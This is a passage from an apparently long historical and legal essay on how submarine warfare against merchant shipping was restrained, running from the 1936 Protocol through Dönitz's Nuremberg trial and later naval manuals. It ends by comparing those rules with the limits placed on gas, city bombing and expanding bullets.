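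The wording left larger questions open. The lawyers who drafted Article 22 had put on record that "merchant vessel" did not cover a ship taking part in hostilities in such a way as to lose its immunity, but they did not say what kind of participation would have that effect. A gun on the stern might count as participation or as legitimate self-defence. Most authorities agreed that a ship in an enemy convoy lost its protection, although the Protocol does not mention convoys. It does not mention radio either, and by the 1930s a merchant ship that reported a submarine's position could summon aircraft to attack the submarine within minutes.

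It also does not mention war zones, which both sides had declared in the previous war. Mallison and Mallison point out that this omission could equally mean that governments accepted such zones or that they forbade them. The German admiral Arno Spindler, a historian of the first submarine campaign, thought that a submarine could sink convoyed ships without warning but that armed ships remained an open question, according to *german submarines and german prize* (2026), a blog post based on the American naval attaché's Berlin diary.

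The rule had one success before the war. In 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, unidentified submarines, widely believed to be Italian, attacked shipping in the Mediterranean. Britain and France organised naval patrols against them, Italy asked to take part, and the attacks ended, as the Naval Submarine League's *The Nyon Arrangement* recounts. However, Italy was not openly at war and could stop without giving up much.

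### Germany's exceptions, September 1939 to January 1940

Germany had copied the Protocol into its prize code, and Hitler's first orders in September 1939 required submarines to follow that code, which they mostly did. Dönitz noted in his war log, which the U-boat Archive publishes as *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, that submarines had brought in two Finnish ships and an Estonian one as prizes. Fisher had thought a submarine could not do this. U-35 sank the Greek steamer *Diamantis*, took her entire crew aboard and landed them in Ireland. The boats that came home in the second half of September reported sinking about twenty merchant ships, or roughly 100,000 tons, though Dönitz did not note how they had treated each one. U-30's commander torpedoed the liner *Athenia* by mistake on 3 September.

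Over the next few months the German navy removed protection from one class of ship after another. The dates below come from Dönitz's log and from the Nuremberg judgment, as published by the history website PHDN. The grounds are those that German officers or their counsel gave.

| Date | Ships that lost protection | How Germany justified it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 1939 | Ships that used their radio when ordered to stop | They were taking part in anti-submarine operations |
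| 2 October | Ships sailing without lights near Britain | A ship that hid its identity at night gave up its immunity |
| 4 October | Enemy ships seen or known to carry guns | A ship equipped to fight was not a "merchant vessel" |
| 17 October | All enemy merchant ships, except passenger liners for a time | Britain was arming its whole merchant fleet, so submarines had to expect resistance |
| 1 to 18 January 1940 | Nearly all ships in certain areas around Britain | Germany had warned neutrals in November that these waters were unsafe |

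Germany never announced that it was abandoning the Protocol. A directive of late September still laid down the prize rules as the general principle but listed exceptions. One exception, for any merchant ship "definitely recognized" as an enemy, could have covered most of the British merchant fleet, though the orders that reached the submarines on 4 October were limited to armed ships.

Commanders took the limits seriously. U-35 met the liner *Aquitania* sailing dark in the Channel and let her pass, because permission to attack darkened ships did not arrive until 48 hours later. The Nuremberg judgment dates that permission to 21 September, but Dönitz's log in the U-boat Archive dates it to 2 October and is probably right. The log is also strong evidence against the Nuremberg prosecution's allegation, reported by PHDN, that Germany had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from 3 September.

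### What Britain did, and what Germany had already planned

The German complaints had a basis in fact. The Admiralty had issued a handbook to merchant captains in 1938. Under its instructions, Britain armed its merchant ships, put many of them in convoy and had them report any submarine they sighted, which the tribunal found had made them part of the navy's warning network. The handbook allowed a merchant ship to fire first only if the enemy had adopted a policy of sinking ships without warning. Britain had thus written reciprocity into its orders on gunfire before the war began, but the duty to report submarines applied whatever Germany did.

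On 6 September the British steamer *Manaar* fired on a submarine. As similar reports came in, Germany announced that it would take steps if merchant ships kept attacking submarines that had stopped them lawfully. The Admiralty announced in reply on 1 October that it had told British ships to ram any U-boat they could. Germany issued its order on armed ships three days later, so each government can be seen as responding to the other.

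The German navy's internal papers make this sequence less convincing as an explanation. Kranzbühler admitted, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, that the high command had drafted an order to attack armed ships without warning on 3 September, the same day it told submarines to obey the prize code. The high command also wrote to the Foreign Office about prohibited zones in the first days of the war. He defended this as only thinking ahead, which he said any country at war may do. On 18 September Admiral Raeder, the head of the navy, told Dönitz of a plan to declare danger zones for British ships as a step towards unrestricted ones. Dönitz objected only on practical grounds. A submerged submarine could seldom make out a ship's nationality in time, so it would either sink many neutral ships or, which he wanted even more to avoid, let British ships escape under neutral flags.

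Dönitz welcomed the orders of 4 October as "better suited to the nature of a U-boat attack" and did not describe them as an answer to British misconduct. Two days later the naval staff asked submarines to report merchant ships that behaved illegally, with signed witness statements, so that Germany could use the cases "for political and propaganda purposes". A staff study of 15 October recommended staying within international law as a matter of principle but taking any measure that might decide the war, even if this created new law. The order to attack all enemy merchant ships followed on 17 October.

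The danger to submarines was also real. In September U-30 stopped the steamer *Fanad Head* and sent a party aboard to examine her. Aircraft appeared, and the commander had to choose between attacking without restriction and losing his men. U-35 reported that patrols in the Channel made it impossible to follow prize law there. Dönitz concluded that submarines acting under prize law made themselves vulnerable and gave up their strengths, surprise and the ability to dive. He was concerned with both survival and efficiency, and he did not separate the two in the log.

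British guns and radios made the rules more dangerous to follow and gave Germany an occasion for each new exception. But the German navy had wanted those exceptions from the first day of the war and would probably have found other occasions. Dönitz's log is good evidence of motive because he wrote it for his own side, as Holtzendorff did in 1916.

### Zones, rescue and the Skagerrak

Dönitz issued an order against rescuing crews in December 1939, according to Nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021). The Robert H. Jackson Center's *direct examination of doenitz* quotes the words "Do not rescue any men" from the order. The exceptions of September and October had mostly concerned the duty to warn, while this order concerned the duty to put people in a place of safety, which mattered at least as much to the sailors.

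Germany found it hardest to present its zones as an application of the rule. On 18 January 1940 the navy allowed submarines to sink ships without warning wherever Germany could blame a mine, but exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet vessels. Kranzbühler said that this misled British defences, but he conceded that the high command mainly wanted to be able to deny the sinkings to neutral governments, some of which would probably not have accepted the German view of the zones. He argued that concealment did not prove illegality and that Britain disguised its own attacks in the same way, by calling its zones mine areas. Those points are fair, but the concealment still suggests that Germany doubted its legal case, because a government that trusts its case usually wants neutrals to hear it.

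Britain had its own zone from April 1940, in the waters around the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Churchill told the House of Commons on 8 May that British submarines there had orders to attack any German ship without warning by day, and any ship at all by night. Germany was supplying its invasion of Norway by sea, so German ships in the area could reasonably be treated as military transports. But the order also covered neutral ships sailing at night with their lights on, and that argument did not apply to them. In August Germany declared a zone around the whole of Britain.

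That summer Britain began denying the use of its ports, throughout the Commonwealth, to any ship without a British warrant, which pushed neutral ships into British service. Mallison and Mallison argue that these ships had joined the war effort and that submarines could therefore lawfully attack them.

### The American order of 7 December 1941

The United States had gone to war in 1917 over unrestricted submarine warfare, but it adopted the practice itself on the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered the fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare" about four and a half hours after the attack, at 5:52 p.m. Washington time according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*. Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, had issued a similar order some hours earlier.

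In *Execute Against Japan*, the American submarine officer Joel Holwitt (2009) argues that the navy's decision to wage unrestricted warfare "was not made on a whim or in reprisal". He rejects the usual explanation, as StrategyPage's *Book Review* describes it, that the navy did so only because of Pearl Harbor. The navy had planned for thirty years to defeat Japan by blockade. Stark's strategy, Plan Dog, called for economic warfare against Japan, but surface ships could not have enforced a blockade until late in the war. Officers spent the last year of peace debating the law and ethics of using submarines instead. They made the decision with almost no civilian involvement, although the president and the State Department had repeatedly condemned such warfare in public.

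The timing favours Holwitt, since a navy is unlikely to overturn two decades of declared policy in an afternoon unless it had already considered doing so. Reprisal is a weaker explanation, because Stark's order was secret and offered Japan no terms. The Americans did have grounds for reprisal, since a Japanese submarine had sunk the unarmed merchant ship *Cynthia Olson* within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but Holwitt thinks Washington probably did not know this when the orders went out. Pearl Harbor does explain how easily crews accepted the orders. One submarine officer later asked, "who could have moral qualms about killing Japanese?"

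There are two reasons for caution about Holwitt's case. First, staff officers prepare for many things that never happen. Kranzbühler used this point to excuse the German draft of 3 September 1939, and anyone who takes American preparation as proof of intent should treat the German draft the same way. Second, the preparation was confined to a small group. Dick Voge, commander of the submarine *Sealion*, found the order as startling as the Japanese attack. American submariners had trained for a lawful war, and their doctrine forbade them even to try to stop and search a merchant ship sailing alone, because it might be armed.

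Holwitt attributes the decision to necessity, arguing that Japan could not fight without imports and that the Pacific war might otherwise have dragged on without a clear result. The outcome gives this some support. Japan began the war with about 6.3 million tons of merchant shipping, and American submarines sank 4.8 million tons, including ships built during the war. But they sank only 180 ships by the end of 1942, and their torpedoes did not work reliably until October 1943. The United States survived that first year without much help from the campaign. "Necessity" here meant that the navy saw no other acceptable way to win completely, which is a weaker claim than Germany's 1915 plea of self-preservation.

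Germany's violation of the rule in the Atlantic also made it easier for the United States to break it in the Pacific, though not through reciprocity, since Japan was not responsible for German conduct. Holwitt argues that Germany's campaign, which Roosevelt had condemned, made unrestricted warfare seem permissible. American neutrality laws had contributed by keeping American ships out of the war zone, so the United States no longer defended its old rights there.

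The American navy made much less effort than the German navy to fit its orders to the Protocol. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried written authorisation to wage unrestricted submarine warfare. Yet the navy's instructions on the law of naval warfare, reissued in April 1944, still bound submarines to Article 22 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty.

Mallison and Mallison later supplied the missing argument that the Protocol protected only merchant ships that took no part in the war effort, and that all the main naval powers had shown by their conduct that they read it this way. The argument fits the 1930 lawyers' statement, and it is stronger for armed ships and convoys than for a lone unarmed freighter. But uniform conduct is weak evidence of a shared interpretation, because the record would look much the same if every navy had broken the rule. The American instructions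 of 1944 suggest that at least one navy officially kept the rule in its old form while its submarines ignored it.

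## The Nuremberg judgment and the law afterwards

By 1945 both sides had sunk merchant ships without warning, but the Protocol of 1936 was still in force. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, with judges from the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union, had to apply it to Dönitz. Its judgment is the fullest court ruling on the cruiser rules, and people have cited it as evidence both that the rules survived the war and that they did not.

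### The findings on submarine warfare

The tribunal was not prepared to hold Dönitz guilty for attacks on British armed merchant ships "in the actual circumstances of this case". The judgment, which PHDN reproduces, cites the ships' guns, convoys and position reports, and the British order to ram submarines. The judges did not declare such attacks lawful in general, and they made no separate finding on unarmed British ships, which the German order of 17 October 1939 had also exposed to attack.

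The prosecution had argued that the British guns were defensive. Three American naval officers who attended the trial doubted this in an October 1946 report, *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* (Navy Department Library). Britain announced on 24 September 1939 that it would soon arm all its merchant ships. Three days later, the officers noted, the Admiralty was planning to give the faster ones depth charges, which are used to destroy submerged submarines.

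The tribunal ruled that Dönitz had violated the Protocol by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships without warning inside the German war zones. The judges reasoned that governments had known about war zones when they negotiated in 1922, 1930 and 1936, yet had written no exception for them into the Protocol.

The judges also found that his orders against rescue violated the Protocol. The defence argued that the submarine's safety came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. "This may be so, but the Protocol is explicit," the judges answered, in the passage printed by PHDN. A commander who could not rescue the crew could not sink the ship, and should let it "pass harmless before his periscope". Fisher had assumed in 1914 that a submarine unable to rescue the crew would sink the ship.

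The judges found these violations but wrote that Dönitz's sentence was "not assessed" on the basis of them. They cited all the facts proved, particularly the British order of May 1940 for the Skagerrak and written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific Fleet. Dönitz received ten years in prison on the rest of the verdict, which included waging aggressive war.

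### Order 154 and the *Laconia* order

The finding on rescue concerned two orders. The earlier was Standing Order 154 of December 1939, in which Dönitz told commanders not to worry about a merchant ship's boats and added that "weather conditions and the distance to land play no part". The Protocol required a commander to consider both before treating lifeboats as a place of safety. Kranzbühler, defending Dönitz, replied that the order had applied only to the few submarines then working close to the English coast, and that the navy had cancelled it in autumn 1940.

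The other order followed the sinking of the British troopship *Laconia*, which was carrying some 1,500 Italian prisoners of war, about a thousand Allied men, and some women and children. The submarine U-156 torpedoed the ship on the night of 12 September 1942, and its crew then heard cries for help in Italian. The captain, Werner Hartenstein, took nearly two hundred survivors aboard, gathered others into lifeboats, and broadcast a promise not to attack any ship that came to help. Dönitz sent more submarines. On 16 September, while U-156 was towing lifeboats and displaying a Red Cross flag, an American-designed four-engined bomber attacked and nearly sank the submarine. Another aircraft attacked a second rescuing submarine the next day.

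Dönitz then ordered all his commanders not to pick people out of the water, right capsized lifeboats or hand over food and water. He wrote that rescue ran counter to the "demands of warfare for the destruction of enemy ships and crews". Commanders were still to capture captains and chief engineers.

In his closing speech, published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, Kranzbühler defended the order as a response to air power. He said a submarine with a clear deck needed at least a minute to dive, and an aircraft could cover about six kilometres in that time. He argued that Dönitz had repeatedly warned the rescuing boats to be careful, that their commanders had still taken too many risks because they wanted to help, and that an absolute ban would take the decision away from them.

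Kranzbühler also claimed that Dönitz had made no distinction between Italians and Allies during the rescue, but the American officers' report contradicts this. The commander of U-507 had kept English women and children aboard overnight before putting them into lifeboats, and Dönitz replied that he had sent the boat "to rescue Italians, not Englishmen and Poles".

The prosecution made the graver charge that the order was a veiled instruction to kill survivors. Karl-Heinz Möhle, who briefed submarine commanders at Kiel, testified that he had been unsure what it meant and had asked Dönitz's staff. They told him that a commander had passed British airmen on a raft, and that Dönitz had said afterwards that the commander should have killed them if he could not capture them. Möhle repeated the story to commanders who asked about the order. A second witness, Peter Heisig, gave similar evidence, but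 he had first given it to help the defence of Heinz Eck, a submarine commander accused of shooting survivors. More than a hundred submarine officers signed a statement that they had never read the order that way.

There was also evidence that Hitler had proposed shooting survivors in May 1942 and that Dönitz and Raeder had refused. The tribunal decided that the prosecution had not proved deliberate killing "with the certainty required", though it said the orders were ambiguous and deserved "the strongest censure".

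The number of deaths the order caused is uncertain. Kranzbühler said that from 1943 about four fifths of the boats were fighting convoys, where rescue would have been impossible anyway. He conceded that some Allied seamen might have died because of the order, but thought it might have saved others, since a man was safer in a lifeboat than on a submarine that would probably not return.

### Kranzbühler's questions for Admiral Nimitz

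On 5 March 1946 Kranzbühler asked the tribunal to let him put written questions to Nimitz about American submarines in the Pacific. The British prosecutor, Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, objected that it was irrelevant whether the United States had broken the law. The defence that the accuser did the same thing is known as *tu quoque*, and the judges had little patience with it. They refused, for example, to hear evidence that British submarines, like German ones, had gone to sea before war broke out.

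Kranzbühler argued instead that the Americans had kept strictly within international law. He told the judges, in the transcript published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, that he did not wish "to prove or even to assert" that they had broken it. The United States and Japan had accepted the same rules as Germany and Britain, and their navies faced the same problems. In his view the rules did not protect merchant ships that had orders to resist, or ships that entered a war zone after a general warning. If the American navy had acted on the same reading as Germany, he argued, that reading was probably correct.

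In a *tu quoque* both sides are guilty. On Kranzbühler's argument both were innocent, and Allied practice became evidence of what the rule meant.

Francis Biddle, the American judge, was sceptical and asked how any navy's conduct could clarify the meaning of a law, since interpreting it was the tribunal's job. Kranzbühler answered that decisions of this importance came from governments, and that the acts of governments, like treaties, are a source of international law. He cited Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, who had told President Truman that international law grows through the actions of governments. When Biddle asked which words in the rule were ambiguous, Kranzbühler named the concept of "merchant vessels."

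Harbin, an American navy lawyer, writes in *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* that it was Biddle who eventually insisted on sending the questions to Nimitz. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Within announced zones, submarines attacked merchant ships without warning, except hospital ships and ships with safe conduct. They generally did not rescue survivors if this meant "undue additional hazard" to the submarine or would keep it from its next task. His reasons were that Japanese merchant ships were usually armed and attacked submarines whenever they could, and that Japanese survivors would not come aboard voluntarily. American crews had rescued people in many cases, and sometimes left survivors rafts and provisions.

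These answers proved that American and German practice was similar, but Kranzbühler also needed to show that the Americans had acted as they did because they thought the Protocol allowed it. International lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*. Without it, similar practice may mean only that both sides broke the rule. Maxwell-Fyfe had raised this problem when he objected that the Americans might have acted in retaliation, which would mean that they accepted the rule and were responding to a breach of it. Nimitz's point about armed Japanese ships fits Kranzbühler's reading better, but it cannot fully explain why the navy issued the order within hours of Pearl Harbor, before its submarines had seen how those ships behaved.

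As a fallback, Kranzbühler argued that even if the Protocol had originally protected ships with orders to resist, governments had since created new law by all acting in the same way. But American conduct from December 1941 could hardly have made German sinkings lawful in 1939 and 1940.

### Lawful, unpunished or lapsed

The judgment is easy to misreport because a court can leave an act unpunished for three different reasons. It may hold that the accused acted lawfully, that he acted unlawfully but should not be punished, or that the rule has lapsed and binds nobody. Only the third holding frees everyone to do the same.

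The finding on armed British ships is closest to the first outcome, though the judges did not call the attacks lawful. The findings on neutral ships and on rescue are clear examples of the second. The tribunal never found that the rule had lapsed, and it could not have convicted Dönitz under a rule that no longer existed. The charge of killing survivors fits neither outcome, because it failed for lack of proof. The law against such killing stayed fully in force, and a British military court had already sentenced Eck to death for breaking it.

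Harbin's article blurs these distinctions when it concludes that violating the Protocol "became an unpunishable offense" and that Nimitz's answers proved the law impractical. The tribunal explained its leniency by the facts of that war, so a court trying an officer whose enemies had kept the rule would not have the same reason to be lenient. On impracticality, the judges convicted Dönitz even though they were willing to assume that rescue was impossible.

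The judges did not explain why Allied conduct should affect the sentence, but the examples they chose match the breaches they had found. The Skagerrak order, like the German zones, exposed neutral ships to attack without warning, and Nimitz's submarines left survivors behind for much the same reasons as German ones. Kranzbühler had asked the court to treat Allied practice as proof of innocence. The tribunal would not accept *tu quoque* as a defence to the charge, but it applied something very like it to the sentence by treating Allied practice as a ground for leniency.

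### The Protocol and the manuals since 1945

The Protocol is still formally in force. In *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping*, Robertson, a retired American admiral and law professor, counts 48 states that had joined by the outbreak of war in 1939. After independence, Tonga (in 1971) and Fiji (in 1973) confirmed that it still bound them, and Robertson knew of no party that had renounced it. But it does not bind every naval power; Harbin points out that China never joined.

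Governments have not replaced it either. In 1949 they agreed a convention on the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, but the main modern treaty on how armed forces may attack, the First Additional Protocol of 1977, largely leaves out fighting between ships. Since 1945 the law has developed mostly through manuals. A naval manual sets out what a government will allow its officers to do, and other governments can read it as that government's view of the law.

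The American manuals that Robertson and Harbin quote show how the list of exceptions grew. In the circumstances below, a warship may sink an enemy merchant ship without first putting the people aboard in a place of safety.

| Circumstance | 1936 Protocol | 1955 manual | 1987 handbook | 2017 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to stop, or resists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sails in an enemy convoy | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
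| Is armed | Not mentioned | If the arms are for offensive use | Yes | If the arms exceed what defence against pirates or terrorists requires |
| Helps enemy intelligence or serves as a naval auxiliary | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belongs to a merchant fleet integrated into the enemy's war effort | Not mentioned | Not listed | If keeping the Protocol would endanger the attacker or defeat its mission | Same condition as in 1987 |

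Robert Tucker, who wrote the 1955 manual, did not think it departed far from the old law. He argued that the cruiser rules had always assumed a clear difference between merchant ships and warships, and that governments had destroyed that difference by drawing their merchant fleets into the fighting. He rejected the argument that submarines deserved exceptions because the rules were hard for them to follow. The United States government took a similar view of its own sailors in 1988, when it decided that wartime service in the merchant marine counted as active military service, though only for veterans' benefits.

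The 1987 handbook abandoned Tucker's position. As reasons to read the Protocol differently, it cited first satellite communications and long-range missiles, then the practice of the Second World War. It also dropped the test of whether a ship's guns were for attack or defence, because an enemy could not be expected to tell which they were for. Robertson wondered whether a few small arms would now justify sinking a ship without warning. The 2017 edition addresses that concern, so the list has not grown wider at every revision.

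The last row of the table departs furthest from the Nuremberg judgment. The tribunal held that a commander who could not comply with the Protocol had to let the ship pass. Under the handbook, a commander who cannot comply may sink the ship if the enemy has integrated its merchant fleet into its war effort. Robertson concluded that the handbook's rules for surface warships left the Protocol in effect only for a totally defenceless ship whose destruction without warning offered no clear military advantage.

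The 2017 handbook excuses a submarine from helping survivors after an attack if doing so would expose it to "undue additional hazard", the words Nimitz had used in 1946, or prevent it from carrying out its mission. The submarine should then report the survivors' position to someone who can help. This departs from the Protocol less than it appears to because, as Kranzbühler had argued, the duty to secure a crew before sinking a protected ship is separate from the duty to search for survivors after a military action, which has always allowed for military needs. What a submarine owes a ship's crew therefore depends almost entirely on whether the ship is still protected.

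Legal and naval experts from several countries worked on that question between 1988 and 1994. They produced the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), which was meant to restate existing law. It binds no government because the experts took part in a personal capacity. Heintschel von Heinegg, in *The Current State of the Law of Naval Warfare*, reports that it won widespread approval even though many of its provisions were compromises between experts who disagreed.

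The manual holds submarines to the same rules as surface ships and keeps the requirement of a place of safety, in almost the Protocol's words. But it also lists activities that can make an enemy merchant ship a "military objective", which a warship may attack outright. Doswald-Beck's *San Remo Manual* (1995), the edition with commentary, gives examples that include laying mines, carrying troops and resupplying warships. Older law would have treated those ships much the same. Other examples, such as carrying military materials, cover more of ordinary trade. The experts had borrowed the idea of a military objective from the treaty of 1977, which used it to protect civilians on land by limiting what armies could attack. At sea it may have expanded what navies could attack, because the older law had allowed direct attack only on merchant ships that gave direct support to the fighting.

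### Did wartime practice change the law?

Alex Kerr, an American navy lawyer, argued in 1955 that the Protocol was "no longer law." Robertson replied the following year that the tribunal had only used its power to reduce a sentence, which did not weaken its finding that Dönitz was guilty.

In his later study, Robertson added evidence from the war. Governments had defended their campaigns either as reprisals or by claiming that the enemy's merchant ships had joined the fighting. A government that pleads reprisal admits that its conduct would otherwise be unlawful, and if it says armed ships are no longer "merchant vessels", it implies that real merchant vessels are still protected. Robertson therefore concluded that the Protocol had not applied in the circumstances of that war but was not defunct.

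This is the better reading of the formal position, but it depends on governments meaning what they say. A government gains little by openly repudiating a humane rule when it can claim an exception, so it might use the same language whether or not it still felt bound. And if the exceptions cover nearly every ship in a major war, the rule may protect sailors no better than if it had lapsed.

Julius Stone, a professor of international law, cared more about the Protocol's usefulness than its status. "War law, even at its most merciful, is no expression of sheer humanity," he wrote. Countries with powerful surface fleets could cut off enemy trade without sinking ships on sight, and Stone thought it futile for them to expect weaker navies to give up their only means of doing so. He took the tribunal's refusal to punish Dönitz as a challenge to lawyers to write rules that navies would follow. Robertson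 noted with regret that Stone had not suggested any. Harbin similarly argues that keeping unrealistic rules may do more harm than good, and he too leaves it to others to write replacements.

Later wars have not settled the argument. When Robertson wrote, no country had used submarines against trade since 1945. The nearest case was the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, in which both sides attacked tankers in the Persian Gulf. Iraqi pilots, flying at the limit of their range, fired missiles at any large radar contact on the Iranian side. Iran attacked ships that had no connection with Iraqi trade, to put pressure on the Gulf states that supported Iraq. Neither side paid much attention to the principles behind the Protocol, but the Iraqi attacks came from aircraft, which the Protocol does not mention.

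### Tolerance and later conduct

The judgment is unusually good evidence of post hoc tolerance because the court found breaches, stated that it would not punish them, and named the Allied conduct that had influenced it. Usually nobody brings a case or explains why not, so tolerance has to be inferred from silence. It is less clear whether the judges thought punishment would be unfair, wanted to spare their own governments embarrassment, or doubted their reading of the Protocol.

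The judgment is much weaker evidence that tolerance leads to further breaches. The campaigns it dealt with were already over, so it cannot have encouraged them. It did affect legal opinion, since Kerr, Stone and Harbin all built arguments on it. But the 1987 handbook justified its wider exceptions by new technology and wartime practice, and it could have cited both even if Dönitz had received a longer sentence for his submarine orders.

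There is also no case to compare with Nuremberg's leniency over sinking without warning. The Allies' attempts to punish submarine officers after the First World War largely failed, so no major submarine campaign has followed a war in which courts punished such sinkings. And it is unclear what lesson a future admiral might draw from Nuremberg, because Dönitz still went to prison for ten years. Claims that leniency towards AI companies invites further breaches likewise need a comparison with cases in which breaches were punished.

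According to Harbin, Nimitz is believed to have said during the trial that the United States would probably wage unrestricted submarine warfare in future naval wars because it had worked in the Pacific. This is the only forecast on record from a commander involved in the case, and it does not mention leniency.

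## Comparisons with gas, bombing and expanding bullets

Governments tried to restrain several other weapons in the same decades as the submarine, and some of those restraints held. The Hague conference of 1899 voted down a ban on submarines but agreed to ban projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, explosives dropped from balloons, and bullets that expand in the body. Scharre and Lamberth found that, of the three, only the bullets stayed off the battlefield. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, yet the main powers hardly used it against one another in the Second, even while their bombers destroyed whole cities.

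The rules and outcomes below follow Scharre and Lamberth. The ratings in between are rougher judgements.

| | Submarines against trade | Bombing of cities | Poison gas | Expanding bullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Warn a merchant ship and secure its crew before sinking it | No attack on undefended towns (1907); pledges to spare civilians (1939) | No use in war (1925) | No use in war (1899) |
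| Clarity | Low: no agreed meaning of "merchant vessel" | Low: lawful targets stood in and near cities | High | High |
| Military value | High | Uncertain, but some air forces expected a great deal | Modest against troops with masks | Modest |
| Ease of compliance | Hard near patrols and armed ships | Hard: bombs often missed | Easy: leave it in store | Easy: issue other bullets |
| Visibility of breaches | Poor if nobody survived | Good, though intent was unclear | Usually good | Fair: wounds and captured ammunition |
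| Outcome | Collapsed in both world wars | Collapsed in 1940 | An earlier ban failed in 1915; this one mostly held in 1939–45 | Mostly held |

The restraints that lasted score better than the others on almost every row. It is therefore easy to see why the cruiser rules were vulnerable, but hard to tell which weakness made them fail.

### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth group the causes of success in arms control under desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its horror, which may lie in the wounds it causes, the civilians it kills or the instability it creates. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, whether their forces can obey it, whether each state can see what the others are doing, and how many states must take part. Arms control has the best chance when both are high.

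They give military value the most weight, as did Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, two legal scholars whose work they build on. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because they are uniquely effective. Gas has some value too, since it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot accurately. But by 1939 the major powers knew that gas would not transform a battle and that the enemy would retaliate with gas. British planners thought explosives would work better than gas against German troops landing on the beaches. They meant to use gas on ports the enemy had captured, where the dockworkers would have no protection.

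Police forces and hunters use expanding bullets because they stop a target more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Soldiers would benefit too, but hardly enough to change the course of a war. The United States never joined the ban, yet its forces use such bullets only in narrow cases such as hostage rescue. Submarines, by contrast, were Germany's only serious means of cutting off British trade and, for the first years of the Pacific war, America's best means of cutting off Japan's.

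The medieval crossbow ban suggests that high military value alone can defeat a rule. Church councils banned the weapon in 1097 and 1139. The ban was very simple, and armies could have complied by using ordinary bows. But the crossbow was very effective, and it was widely used by the end of the twelfth century.

The history of gas comes closest to a controlled comparison, because one restraint on it failed and a later one held. The declaration of 1899 covered only gas delivered by projectiles. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* also quotes its reciprocity clause, under which the declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves and lapsed once a non-party joined either side. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders and let 170 tons of chlorine drift towards the French and British lines. Germany argued that the declaration did not mention cylinders.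 The protocol of 1925 closed this gap by banning all use of gas in war, although many states announced that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used it first.

Scharre and Lamberth think the decisive change between 1915 and 1939 was in what armies knew about gas. In 1915 it was untried and might have broken the stalemate in the trenches, but by 1939 it had killed and maimed on a huge scale without deciding anything. Better drafting probably did not make the difference, because Germany had used gas projectiles before it needed the argument about cylinders. It had fired thousands of shells filled with chemical irritants in October 1914 and January 1915, to no effect.

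Even then, the restraint held mainly between powers that could retaliate. Japan used gas against China, which had no gas of its own. This suggests that deterrence explains the restraint better than moral disapproval does, but the question is still open for chemical weapons generally. Kovačević, Afrimadona and Claar concluded from a statistical study that a norm against use best explains the decline of chemical warfare. *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, a reply in the same journal, disputes how they presented their data and argues that other explanations remain possible.

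### Focal points and the bombs on London

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that two sides at war who can barely communicate settle on a limit by looking for a focal point, a line so simple and visible that each can expect the other to choose it. "No gas" is such a line. "Some gas", he wrote, "raises complicated questions of how much, where, under what circumstances". A rule that allowed gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, might have made sense, but each side would have had to guess how the other understood it.

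The limits on bombing were much closer to "some gas". In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities as long as their opponents also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily, on the grounds that the city was defended. Poland could do little in return. Germany was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate, and Hitler ordered his forces not to provoke an air war. Britain attacked German ships but at first did not bomb targets on land.

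These limits shifted gradually. In May 1940 German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Britain began to bomb oil, rail and industrial sites in German cities, but its bombing was so inaccurate that in practice it was bombing the cities themselves. Germany replied with small raids on British industry and airfields. Hermann Göring, the commander of the German air force, told it to avoid unnecessary civilian deaths, and only Hitler could order "terror attacks" in reprisal.

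On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers lost their way, overshot aircraft factories and oil refineries some twenty miles east of London, and bombed the capital instead, killing four people (Legro 1994, *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*). Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin. Hitler told a public meeting that Germany would "eradicate their cities", and the London Blitz followed. Scharre and Lamberth argue that neither government had calculated that it would gain from bombing cities. They attribute the bombing to accident, miscalculation and anger, with each side believing it was retaliating.

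The episode supports Schelling only in part. By August 1940 most of the limits on bombing were blurred, but sparing the capitals was still a simple and visible line, and neither air force had yet bombed the other side's capital. German crews crossed that line by mistake because they had lawful targets nearby. Gas was much easier to control. It stayed in depots under central command, so an army was unlikely to start using it because a few crews got lost at night. Scharre and Lamberth mention this advantage but emphasize simplicity more. The London raid suggests that control mattered at least as much.

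Submarine commanders were in much the same position as bomber crews. They were already at sea among merchant ships and had to decide for themselves, looking through a periscope, whether a ship had lost its protection. Root's proposed ban on using submarines against trade would at least have given them a simpler instruction. It never came into force, so nobody knows whether a clear rule would have survived when the weapon was so useful.

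### Military culture and accidents

On the night of 11 May 1940, three days before the Rotterdam raid and well before the mistaken bombing of London, British bombers attacked the German town of Mönchengladbach, possibly also by mistake. Germany did not retaliate, and Hitler reportedly assumed that someone on the British side had lost his head. Legro, a political scientist, asks why some accidents led to escalation when others that were just as provocative did not.

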